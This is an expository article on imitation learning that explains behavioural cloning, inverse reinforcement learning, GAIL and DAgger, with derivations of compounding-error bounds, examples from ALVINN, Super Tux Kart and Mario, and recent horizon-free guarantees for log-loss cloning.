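# Compounding errors and brittleness in policies learned from demonstrations: behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

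## Two ways to learn a policy from demonstrations, and how such policies fail

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person at the controls, a hand-written program or another trained system. The method is common in robotics, self-driving cars and character animation. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, people usually use it because demonstrating a behaviour can be easier or safer than programming it, expressing it as a formula to optimise, or letting a robot experiment freely.

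There are two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning (BC) copies the expert's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a goal that would explain those actions, then trains a policy to pursue it. Either method can produce a policy that closely matches the expert on recorded data but goes wrong once it acts on its own.

### A car that has to stay in its lane

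Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and put out a steering direction. A person drove for about five minutes at four miles an hour while the network trained on each new image paired with the person's steering at that moment. It could then drive alone at up to 20 miles an hour, processing 25 images a second.

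A state s is the situation at one moment, which for the van includes its position in the lane, its heading and speed, and the bend ahead. An observation is the sensor output, here a coarse image that omits much of the state. In much of the theory, the system acts on the state itself rather than on an observation. An action a is a steering command. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π maps each observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and π* is the expert's policy.

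One drive from start to finish is an episode, and the horizon H is its number of steps. A reward r(s, a) scores each step, say 1 for a step inside the lane and 0 for a step outside it. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and J(π) is the return that policy π earns on average. The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learner's:

J(π*) − J(π)

Forty seconds of driving at 25 images a second gives H = 1,000. An expert who never leaves the lane then has an expected return of 1,000, and a policy that spends an average of a quarter of each drive on the verge has an imitation gap of 250. In imitation learning, the learner never receives these rewards and has only the demonstrations to learn from.

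### Behavioural cloning and the states it leaves out

The idea of cloning goes back at least to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary supervised-learning dataset, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. Given M recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), training looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise the average disagreement:

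(1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The function ℓ is a penalty. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it is usually the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. For discrete actions, the standard penalty is −log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ), which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that this second form treats the pairs as independent, although each state depends on the action before it. Training does not involve running the car.

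Every sᵢ in the sum is a state that the expert visited, and a competent driver visits only a narrow range of states. Pomerleau recognised that because the human driver kept the van in the middle of the road, the network would never learn how to return from the edge. He therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to six degrees off course. A simple steering model supplied the correction that would bring the van back. This worked because the camera's position was known and the right correction was easy to calculate, conditions that few tasks meet.

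In one simple case the mismatch between what cloning minimises and what matters has an exact form. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the reward is 1 when the learner picks that action and 0 otherwise. Then, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, note in terms of costs instead of rewards,

J(π*) − J(π) = H × (the rate at which π disagrees with π* on states that π visits)

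Cloning reduces the rate at which the learned policy disagrees with π* on states that π* visits. This rate is the one-step error ε, and it can differ from the rate of disagreement on states the learned policy visits once the two policies visit different states. The difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it reaches when it acts is called covariate shift. It arises because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and its next observations, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*.

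With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and a horizon of H = 1,000 steps, mistakes that did not affect later steps would add up to an average of one wrong step per drive, or Hε in general. Errors compound when early mistakes cause later ones, so that the imitation gap grows faster with the horizon than Hε. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the horizon. Roboticists often cite compounding error as a reason for action chunking, in which a policy predicts several future actions and executes some of them before observing again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises and then tests the argument that making fewer decisions per episode gives a policy fewer chances to drift.

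Measuring a policy's error on held-out demonstrations, the usual check in supervised learning, gives little warning of these failures because the states in those demonstrations also come from the expert. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Block and colleagues that small fluctuations in the loss during training can accompany disproportionately large, sometimes oscillating, changes in a cloned policy's performance.

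### Inferring a reward, then training on it

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never passed. IRL infers a reward function from what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs. A policy trained on that reward can choose a sensible turn at the unfamiliar junction.

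Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to maximise a reward. The full IRL-then-RL pipeline usually runs as a loop:

1. Start with the demonstrations, a provisional reward and a policy that may know nothing yet.
2. Run the policy in the environment or a simulator, and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
3. Compare this record with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores better than the learner's.
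4. Use RL to improve the policy's score on the adjusted reward.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the learner's behaviour is close enough to the expert's. Keep the policy and drop the reward.

Cloning lacks step 2. *Interaction* means running the learner's own policy during training, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that the pipeline requires it. A simulated van that drifts onto the verge produces data about the verge. If the inferred reward is low there, RL makes the steering that led to the verge less likely and the steering that leads back more likely, even though no demonstration showed the way back. This takes a great many trials, which are slow in simulation and possibly dangerous on a road.

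Step 3 is difficult because many rewards fit the same expert. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's, but the learner learns nothing from it. Algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing among rewards. Apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, picks the reward under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on it, and repeats until the margin is close to zero. Maximum-entropy methods choose the most random distribution over behaviour that still matches the demonstrations.

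Finding the true reward may not be necessary, at least for acting in the environment used for training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the lane's centre, sharpness of steering and speed. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals over an episode. A policy whose totals nearly match the expert's must therefore earn nearly the expert's return, for any weights of bounded size. But if the features leave out something the expert cared about, matching their totals guarantees little.

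Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) is the standard modern instance, and it needs no hand-made list of features. A second neural network, the discriminator, estimates D(s, a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Each round runs the current policy, trains the discriminator to distinguish the learner's pairs from the expert's, and then trains the policy by RL on the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)). A pair with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.3, and a pair with D = 0.3 gets about 0.36. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, and ideally training ends when it can no longer distinguish the learner's pairs from the expert's.

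Ho and Ermon present GAIL as a way to extract a policy directly, "as if" by RL following IRL. It does not finish inferring a reward before RL begins, but the usual practice afterwards is the same as for methods that do. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) observe in *Imitating, Fast and Slow* that practitioners use the inferred reward only to obtain a policy, then discard the reward and deploy the policy alone.

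### Drift, disturbance and misleading inputs

Published accounts are quick to blame compounding errors whenever an imitating policy fails. At least three different things can go wrong.

One way such policies fail is by drifting because of their own errors, even though nothing in the world has changed since training. The van misjudges a bend slightly, ends up a little to the right, receives an image unlike those it trained on, and steers worse as a result. Santana's list of ordinary causes for the first small error includes a network too limited to reproduce the expert and too few demonstrations to cover the task. How much an error matters depends on the road. The recoverability constant μ is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road μ is small, but beside a steep drop it may be most of the episode's return.

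An outside disturbance can make a policy fail even if it copies the expert perfectly on every demonstrated state. For example, a gust of wind can push the van somewhere the expert never was. A test-time perturbation is a disturbance of this kind that was absent from training. It can affect the executed action, the observation or the dynamics. Noise in the executed action makes the wheels turn slightly more or less than commanded. Noise in the observation corrupts the image or the position reading. Changes to the dynamics alter what follows from an action, either through random jolts to the next state or through a lasting difference such as ice or a heavier load. Qi and colleagues test random jolts and noise in the executed action.

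Observation errors divide further into noise, which varies from moment to moment, and offsets, which persist. A shaking camera's errors partly average out over successive images, whereas a camera mounted slightly crooked always shows the lane in the wrong place. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied both in simulated robot arms whose policies were trained on noisy readings of an object's position. The policies learned to give the reading less weight and rely partly on the arm's own position, which in the demonstrations indicates where the object is, because the human was steering the arm towards it. On one task, with 12 millimetres of noise, a class of policies kept only 23% of its normal sensitivity to the reading.

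This apparently good protection against a faulty sensor, measured on single actions from recorded states, did not last once the policies moved the arm themselves, because the arm's position then reflected their own earlier, mistaken aim. In all 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks, a persistent offset shifted the arm's aim by more than the single-action measurement implied, and in eight the aim shifted by the full offset. The experiments were in simulation with artificial noise, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to real robots. Real robots probably do share the cause of the failure, which is that a constant sensor error looks exactly like a real difference in the object's position until the gripper touches something.

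Another kind of failure comes from relying on a misleading input. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because its internal detectors for the road were weak and it had been steering largely by the ditch, which was now on the left. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy can predict braking very well from the light, on both training data and held-out demonstrations, and then fail to brake on the road because the light stays off until the policy brakes. Unlike the ditch, the light becomes misleading without a change of scene, because the policy's own actions now control it. Spencer and colleagues therefore regard such cases as another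 form of covariate shift.

One of these failures can cause another, which is partly why they are so often confused. A gust that moves the van half a metre is a disturbance; if the policy then steers badly from the unfamiliar position, the rest of the episode is drift. Qi and colleagues attribute the brittleness of imitation policies under small perturbations to compounding errors, and they group nuisance inputs with motor noise as test-time changes. Comparisons in a simulator can help separate the causes. Drift appears even without a perturbation. The effect of a disturbance is clearest when the policy is compared with an expert facing the same disturbance, since some of the loss may be unavoidable. If masking an input and retraining makes the policy drive better, that input was probably misleading it.

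Researchers hold five main views of why these policies fail and what prevents it. The oldest is that cloning compounds errors unless an expert corrects the learner on the states it reaches. Others answer that cloning suffices when the loss and the model class are right. Researchers in control theory warn that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even under stable dynamics. Ho and Ermon argue that a learned reward plus RL prevents compounding because the reward ranks whole trajectories rather than single steps. Qi and colleagues find the resulting policies still brittle and would keep the reward to use for planning during deployment. These views differ on four questions: whether the learner's model class contains the expert's policy (the realizable case) or not (the misspecified case), and whether the expert is reliable; whether the failures come from compounding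 errors or from how policies use the past; whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change; and how much small perturbations degrade cloned policies and those trained with RL.

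## The view that cloning compounds errors unless an expert corrects the learner

The oldest view took its modern form at Carnegie Mellon University, two decades after ALVINN drove there. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that covariate shift can make a cloned policy's imitation gap grow with the square of the horizon, and proposed methods in which the learner practises while the expert can still help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) then introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the best-known algorithm of this kind.

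Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, illustrates this view with driving lessons, where watching someone else drive is not enough and a learner has to take the wheel while an instructor corrects the mistakes. The view persists in Swamy's (2026) *Efficient Interactive Learning*, which treats interaction as the way to get data from the states an agent's own errors lead it to.

### Where the square of the horizon comes from

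Suppose a task lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits, averaged over the H steps. Suppose also that the expert and the learner start in the same state and face the same randomness, so that the same action in the same state has the same result for both.

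1. Until the learner first picks a different action, the two runs are identical. Its first mistake therefore happens in a state that the expert visits.
2. The chance of a disagreement at any one step of the expert's run is ε on average, so the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is no more than Hε.
3. After the first mistake, ε puts no limit on what the learner does. At worst it loses all the remaining reward, which is at most H.

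Multiplying the chance of a mistake by the most it can cost gives Ross and Bagnell's bound:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Hε × H = H²ε

In the theorem, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which is easy to get wrong. Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with ε measured on the learner's states. The inequality still holds, but it is weaker than necessary, because a low error rate on the learner's own states supports a much better bound (derived below). Cloning controls only the error on the expert's states, which is why its guarantee contains H².

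For a concrete case, suppose that one mistake costs 1 on the step where it happens and 1 on every later step. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step until its first mistake, it has gone wrong by step t with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over the episode gives the expected loss:

H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε

If someone corrects each mistake at once, it costs 1 and no more, and the expected loss is Hε. With ε = 0.001 the numbers are:

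| Horizon H | Loss if no mistake is ever corrected | Loss if each is corrected at once | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Without expert correction, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The loss is about half the bound at first, because a typical mistake comes halfway through the episode and affects only the second half. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, since a policy cannot lose more than the whole return.

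As a general statement, the bound has the right order of growth. Ross and colleagues credit Kääriäinen with showing in 2006 that errors grow the same way in sequence prediction when a program trains with the correct previous output as its input but later has to use its own output.

### LOOP and CLIFF

The table compares having someone correct every mistake with having no corrections at all. In practice, a correction is useful only if the learner can still recover from the mistake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use two tiny tasks to separate recoverable mistakes from unrecoverable ones.

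In LOOP, the aim is to spend time in state s₁, and the expert always moves towards it. A wrong action can put the learner in state s₂, from which the right action leads straight back. The expert never visits s₂, so the demonstrations don't cover it, and a cloned policy may keep choosing wrongly there until the episode ends. With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, such a policy has the expected loss of 18.8 shown in the table. An expert label for s₂ is enough to fix this. The learner still slips occasionally, but each slip now adds only about 1 to the loss, so the expected loss falls to about 0.2.

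In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the learner into a state it cannot leave, where it receives no reward for the rest of the episode. Expert labels for that state cannot change the outcome, so the learner can reduce its loss only by falling less often. To get the loss down to 0.2 at H = 200, it would need an error rate of about 0.00001, a hundredth of what it had, and the required rate keeps shrinking as the horizon grows.

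The recoverability constant μ measures this difference, and is 1 in LOOP and about H in CLIFF. Swamy and colleagues stress that μ depends on the possible rewards as well as on the expert. For example, a driver who clips a cone and returns to the lane a moment later loses very little if the reward counts steps in the lane, but loses the whole reward if it is given only for a clean run.

Examples like these show that cloning can do badly even with a low error rate, but they don't show that it will. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning from a single demonstration has a loss of exactly zero on the example in Ross and Bagnell's paper. The quadratic loss in that example is for a hypothetical learner defined to err with probability ε. The example counts against cloning only if there is some reason a real learner would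 keep making errors at that rate, such as too little data or a model too simple to copy the expert.

### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy, forward training, uses a separate policy for every step of the episode. The policies already trained run until step t, where the expert takes over, and the policy for step t trains on what the expert does. Each policy therefore learns from the kinds of states it will encounter, including those that earlier policies' mistakes lead to. However, an episode of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

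Their other method, SMILe, avoids this by keeping a random mixture of policies. The mixture starts as only the expert, and each round transfers some of the expert's share to a newly trained policy. But the early, bad policies stay in the mixture, and the controller may pick one of them at any moment.

DAgger ends up with a single ordinary policy:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on these demonstrations by cloning.
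2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken. The labels go into the dataset, and nobody executes them.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

Step 2 can optionally let the expert choose each executed action in round i with probability βᵢ, which shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This keeps poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never see.

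To see what the procedure guarantees, start with a run in which the expert makes every decision. Let the learner make the first decision, then the first two, and so on until it makes all H. Each change replaces one of the expert's actions with the learner's, in a state the learner has reached, and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. That costs nothing if the two agree in that state, and at most μ if they differ. Summing over the H changes gives

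J(π*) − J(π) ≤ μHε

where ε is now the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself visits.

DAgger aims to find a policy with a low error rate of this second kind. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy and incurs a loss for that policy's errors on the states it leads to. Retraining on everything collected so far is a "no-regret" strategy when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Over many rounds, the learner's average error therefore comes close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight for the same states. If that hindsight error is ε_N, at least one policy in the sequence must have an error of about ε_N or less on its own states, because they cannot all be worse than average. Its imitation gap is then at most μHε_N plus a constant. This bound requires the number of rounds to grow roughly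 in proportion to μH, and faster if each round supplies only a few runs.

The size of this benefit depends mainly on μ. With H = 1,000 and an error rate of 0.001, μ = 5 limits the loss to about 5, ignoring the constant. If μ = 1,000, the limit is 1,000, which is the whole return and no better than the bound for cloning. Ross and colleagues expect μ to stay small when the expert can return within a few steps to roughly where it would otherwise have been, as is probably the case in ordinary lane keeping.

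The other condition, which DAgger cannot ensure, is that ε_N be small. This requires some policy in the learner's class to match the expert tolerably well on all the states that the successive policies visited, including the strange ones. According to Bagnell, either some policy in the sequence has a loss of roughly Hε, or the labelled data become too hard for the learner to fit. The formal result also does not cover deep neural networks, whose training losses are not convex, but Bagnell says the method works remarkably well in practice even where the theorem does not apply.

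### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues' experiments are old and used very simple learners, but they are still the clearest illustration of the argument. The first used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the steering. The learner computed a steering angle five times a second as a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image, while the kart moved at constant speed. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of training data, about 1,000 labelled images.

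The cloned controller did not improve with more laps of expert driving. Bagnell reports that it failed three to four times per lap. SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

Bagnell uses this case to argue against two other explanations: overfitting and a model too simple for the task. The cloned controller had not overfitted, since its error on held-out images was close to its training error. A linear controller was good enough for the track, since DAgger found one that stayed on it. The argument is convincing about overfitting but less convincing about the model. A linear controller that can stay on the track may still be unable to reproduce the human's steering, and then no number of demonstrations would bring its error to zero. Ross and colleagues blame the data, saying that the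 laps were all much alike and contained little about recovery. The experiment does not separate the effects of the model from those of the data, and it covers one track.

The second experiment used Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps past gaps and enemies. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the exact result of each action. The learner used only features of the screen image, with one linear classifier for each of four buttons. Each of 20 rounds supplied 5,000 labelled steps, and the score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

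The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right beside one. Controllers trained with the iterative methods encountered that situation in their own runs and learned to get out of it. DAgger's controller covered 2,980 units when the learner made all the decisions after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of decisions halved each round. When the expert's share shrank by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and had not levelled off by the end. Even the best controller covered about 70% of an average stage, on a difficulty setting that an average human player finds fairly easy.

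In a third test, a program read handwritten words one character at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next. Reading each character separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous character raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The small gain makes sense because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the next character unchanged.

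Bagnell also describes a drone that Ross and colleagues later trained with DAgger to fly between the trees of a dense forest, nearly as well as a human pilot. It still crashed sometimes, but for a different reason. The controller reacted only to what was in view, so the drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell suggests giving the controller a memory.

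Expert corrections can also fail because of the choice of loss. In a toy version of forest flight, Swamy and colleagues had an expert pass trees on either side. DAgger's learner tried to match the average of the expert's actions, and the average of swerving left and swerving right is flying straight into the tree. More labels did not help, but a loss that rewarded avoiding the tree in either direction did.

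### When asking the expert does not help

Rajaraman and colleagues approached the subject from the other end and asked how well any algorithm could possibly do with N demonstrations. They studied tabular problems, which have a finite number of states, |S|, and no assumed resemblance between one state and another. If the expert is deterministic, cloning can copy the recorded action in every state it has seen. It goes wrong only in states missing from the data, and at a given step the expert is in such a state with probability of order |S|/N. Using this as ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound gives an expected imitation gap of order

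|S|H²/N

To keep the same guarantee over twice the horizon, one needs four times as many demonstrations.

They then proved that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on this order, even one that acts for N episodes itself and can ask the expert for the right action at every step. The proof uses a larger variant of CLIFF. If the learner takes the expert's action, the next state is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution in which nearly all states are rare, each with probability 1/(N + 1). Any other action leads to a dead end without reward. The expert's action in a given state may differ from one time step to the next, so N episodes offer only N chances to observe the right action for each step. Many of the rare states go unseen, and the learner can only guess when it later meets one.

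Asking the expert questions does not help here, because the learner has nothing useful to ask about in the dead end. A learner that ignores the expert's advice wastes the rest of its episode. Its best plan is to follow that advice throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

This result rules out the claim that expert corrections always prevent compounding, but it does not refute DAgger. In this construction one wrong action can lose nearly the entire return, so μ is about H and DAgger's own guarantee is no better than H²ε. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, went on to study interaction in tasks where μ is limited, which is where one would expect it to help.

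Knowing the dynamics helps even in the tabular setting and without further queries to the expert. A learner that knows where each action leads can work out how to recover from a mistake and which actions lead to states the expert never visits. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the demonstrations. Elsewhere it chooses actions so that its visits to states match those in the other half. The gap is then at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, better than cloning by a factor of √H. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can get below order |S|H/N. The algorithm is mostly of theoretical interest, since the optimisation it requires is generally intractable over long horizons.

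Tabular problems are also an unusually hard test. On a real road, similar positions call for similar steering, and the same rule applies in the first minute and the fifth. A learner that can exploit this can draw on far more than N separate examples at each step. Newer work on cloning with the log loss has also removed the dependence on the horizon under suitable conditions.

Recent research gives a somewhat different justification for the old view, which is that interaction may help a smaller model learn successfully. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) presents OVI, an algorithm that queries the expert on the learner's own states but does not try to copy the expert's exact choices. The learner only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, meaning the expected return from taking a given action and leaving the rest to the expert. This function is often simpler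 than the expert's policy, which may include arbitrary preferences between equally good actions. As the learner's network shrank, OVI did better than both methods that used values without interaction and methods that used interaction to copy the policy. The gain therefore came from combining expert queries with a different learning target.

### The cost of the expert's time

All of this assumes that an expert is available to answer queries. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could easily label 100,000 steps, which would be much harder for a person. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) describes one standard form of query, in which the expert receives the full sequence of states from a run and returns an action for each. For the forty-second drive with H = 1,000, the expert would have to make 1,000 steering judgements, and DAgger needs a new set every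 round.

The labels may also be poor. In step 3 the expert says what to do, but the learner's action is the one that takes effect. Spencer and colleagues call DAgger impractical in many settings because a person has to react quickly while getting no response from the controls. Letting the expert make some of the decisions, chosen at random, is hardly better. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that the expert's actions still take effect only part of the time, which weakens the feedback and may lower data quality.

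The usual reply is to let the expert take over only when needed. In HG-DAgger, developed by Kelly and colleagues, the policy drives while a person watches. When something is going wrong, the person takes full control until it is safe to hand back, and the system trains on those stretches of human driving. This produces fewer labels, but they come from someone who can feel the vehicle respond. They also concentrate on situations caused by the learner's own mistakes, which demonstrations lack according to the original argument. However, DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly, because it depends on labels for all the states the learner visits, and HG-DAgger provides none for states where the person did not intervene.

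That gap matters most when the expert reacts late. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path and heads for a tree. If the expert steps in just before the crash, the data show how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to avoid veering off. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, late takeovers were less effective overall than prompt ones, even though they start from worse positions and so might have been expected to make the policy more robust.

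Unplanned delays also occurred. The human experts supervising the policies sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes noticed a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. These delays will probably get worse as policies improve, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely needs correction.

Zhu and colleagues also learn from the period before the expert takes over. They train a cost function that gives higher costs to stretches of driving that ended in an intervention than to comparable stretches that did not, allowing for how late the expert was. They then train the policy to copy the expert where there are labels and to keep the learned cost low elsewhere. On three simulated traffic tasks and a simulated humanoid robot, this outperformed methods that ignored the delays, with fewer crashes and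 no loss of task performance. The expert still has to watch every run and estimate afterwards how late each intervention was.

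## The view that cloning suffices when the loss and the model class are right

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound shows that the imitation gap grows as H² in the worst case, even when the learner can query the expert. Either imitation is hopeless on long tasks, or the worst case bears little resemblance to the tasks people train on. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the best case for the second explanation. They prove that cloning with the log loss can need no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner's policy class contains the expert and is not too complex. If every step has its own reward, the imitation gap grows in proportion to H, a rate people had thought required an interactive expert.

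This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound of H²ε, which is correct for any given ε. Foster and colleagues object to the later practice of multiplying a standard supervised-learning estimate of ε by H².

### Log loss as a fit to whole demonstrations

The log loss adds up −log π(a | s) over every recorded state and action. To see what minimising it achieves, write a whole demonstration as a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H). The probability that policy π produces τ is

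P^π(τ) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_H | s_H)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the dynamics are unknown, but they are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

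Santana's complaint that the log loss treats dependent pairs as independent does not matter here, because the formula already includes each state's dependence on the action before it. The argument only needs the demonstrations to be independent of one another. Maximum likelihood theory can then treat the data as n samples, each a complete trajectory, and H does not appear in the analysis.

Language models fit the same description. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and next-token training is cloning with the log loss. For a maths problem graded only as right or wrong, the total reward is 0 or 1 however long the solution is, so R, the range of the total reward, is 1.

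### From similar trajectories to a small imitation gap

The proof measures how far apart two policies are by the Hellinger distance between the trajectories they produce. In the scaling that Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, use, its square is

D² = ½ Σ_τ (√P^π*(τ) − √P^π̂(τ))²

where π̂ is the learned policy. D² is 0 if the two policies produce every trajectory with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same trajectory.

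For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, a short argument connects D² to the imitation gap.

1. Take a trajectory τ from the expert, and let w(τ) be the probability that the learner would have chosen the expert's action at every step of it. Multiplying out the square in the definition gives D² = 1 − E[√w], where E is the average over the expert's trajectories.
2. The probability that the learner disagrees at least once along the expert's run is 1 − E[w]. Since 1 − w = (1 − √w)(1 + √w), and the second factor is never more than 2, this probability is at most 2D².
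3. If the learner never disagrees, it earns exactly what the expert earns. If it does disagree, it loses at most R.

The imitation gap is therefore at most 2R·D². For example, a learner that picks the expert's action with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps has w = 0.37 and D² = 0.39. It disagrees with the expert at least once in 63% of runs, which is below the 79% limit from step 2.

It remains to show that cloning makes D² small. Suppose the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert. A policy at squared distance D² from the expert can make n demonstrations look at least as probable as the expert's own policy does, but the chance of such luck is no more than (1 − D²)ⁿ, which is below e^(−nD²). Adding up these chances over all the policies in Π shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy with D² above log(|Π|/δ)/n loses to the expert's policy on likelihood. The maximum-likelihood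 policy cannot lose to it, so it must be closer than that. Putting the pieces together,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2R × log(|Π|/δ)/n

Up to the constant, this is Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a deterministic expert. Neither H nor the recoverability constant μ appears in it. Falling off CLIFF on the first step loses the whole return, but R already covers a loss of that size. The bound holds for every reward with range R, so the learner doesn't need to know the reward. However, as Sriraman and colleagues recall from the 2024 paper, for any two policies some reward makes the gap at least a constant fraction of R·D², so a learner that doesn't know the reward can't avoid the dependence on D² and has to get the trajectories right.

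Neural networks form an infinite class, so log|Π| can't be used directly. Foster and colleagues instead use a finite set of policies that approximates every policy in the class to within a small tolerance γ in log-probability. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) restates their bound as D² being at most about 6 log(2N/δ)/n + 4γ, where N is the size of the smallest such set. For well-behaved classes, log N is roughly the number of adjustable parameters times a logarithmic factor.

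That can be a very large number. For a small network with 4,000 weights stored in 8 bits each, log|Π| is about 22,000, so the finite-class bound is vacuous until there are more than 44,000 demonstrations. Yet Pomerleau's van learned to steer from five minutes of driving. The theorem describes how the amount of data needed scales with the horizon, but it is nearly useless for predicting how much a particular robot needs.

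### Where the older analysis loses a factor of H

The older analysis starts by bounding the one-step error ε. Supervised learning theory gives roughly ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n, and Ross and Bagnell's bound turns this into a loss of up to H² log(|Π|/δ)/n. With 1,000 steps, a reward of up to 1 per step, 10,000 demonstrations, and a policy class small enough that log(|Π|/δ) = 10, this gives ε ≤ 0.001 and a possible loss of 1,000, which is the entire return, while the new bound limits the loss to 2.

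A learner with an error rate of 0.001 may spread its mistakes thinly, at about one per drive. It then goes wrong in most drives and may lose a great deal (368 in the earlier table). But it would also disagree with the demonstrations about 10,000 times, while the expert's own policy, which is in the class, never disagrees with them. Training with the log loss would therefore never choose this learner.

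The mistakes may instead be concentrated, with the learner wrong at every step of one drive in a thousand and perfect on the rest. If the class contains enough policies like this, one of them might match all 10,000 demonstrations. It would still do little harm, because only one drive in a thousand goes wrong and the loss on that drive is at most 1,000, so the average loss is at most 1.

The older analysis combines the error rate from the concentrated case with the damage from the thinly spread one. Each bound is tight on its own, but no learner that fits the data can reach both at once. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by directly bounding the probability of making at least one mistake in a trajectory.

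Here n counts demonstrations rather than steps, so ten thousand drives of 1,000 steps each contain ten million labelled steps. "Horizon-free" means that the number of drives need not rise with their length, although the total hours of driving still do.

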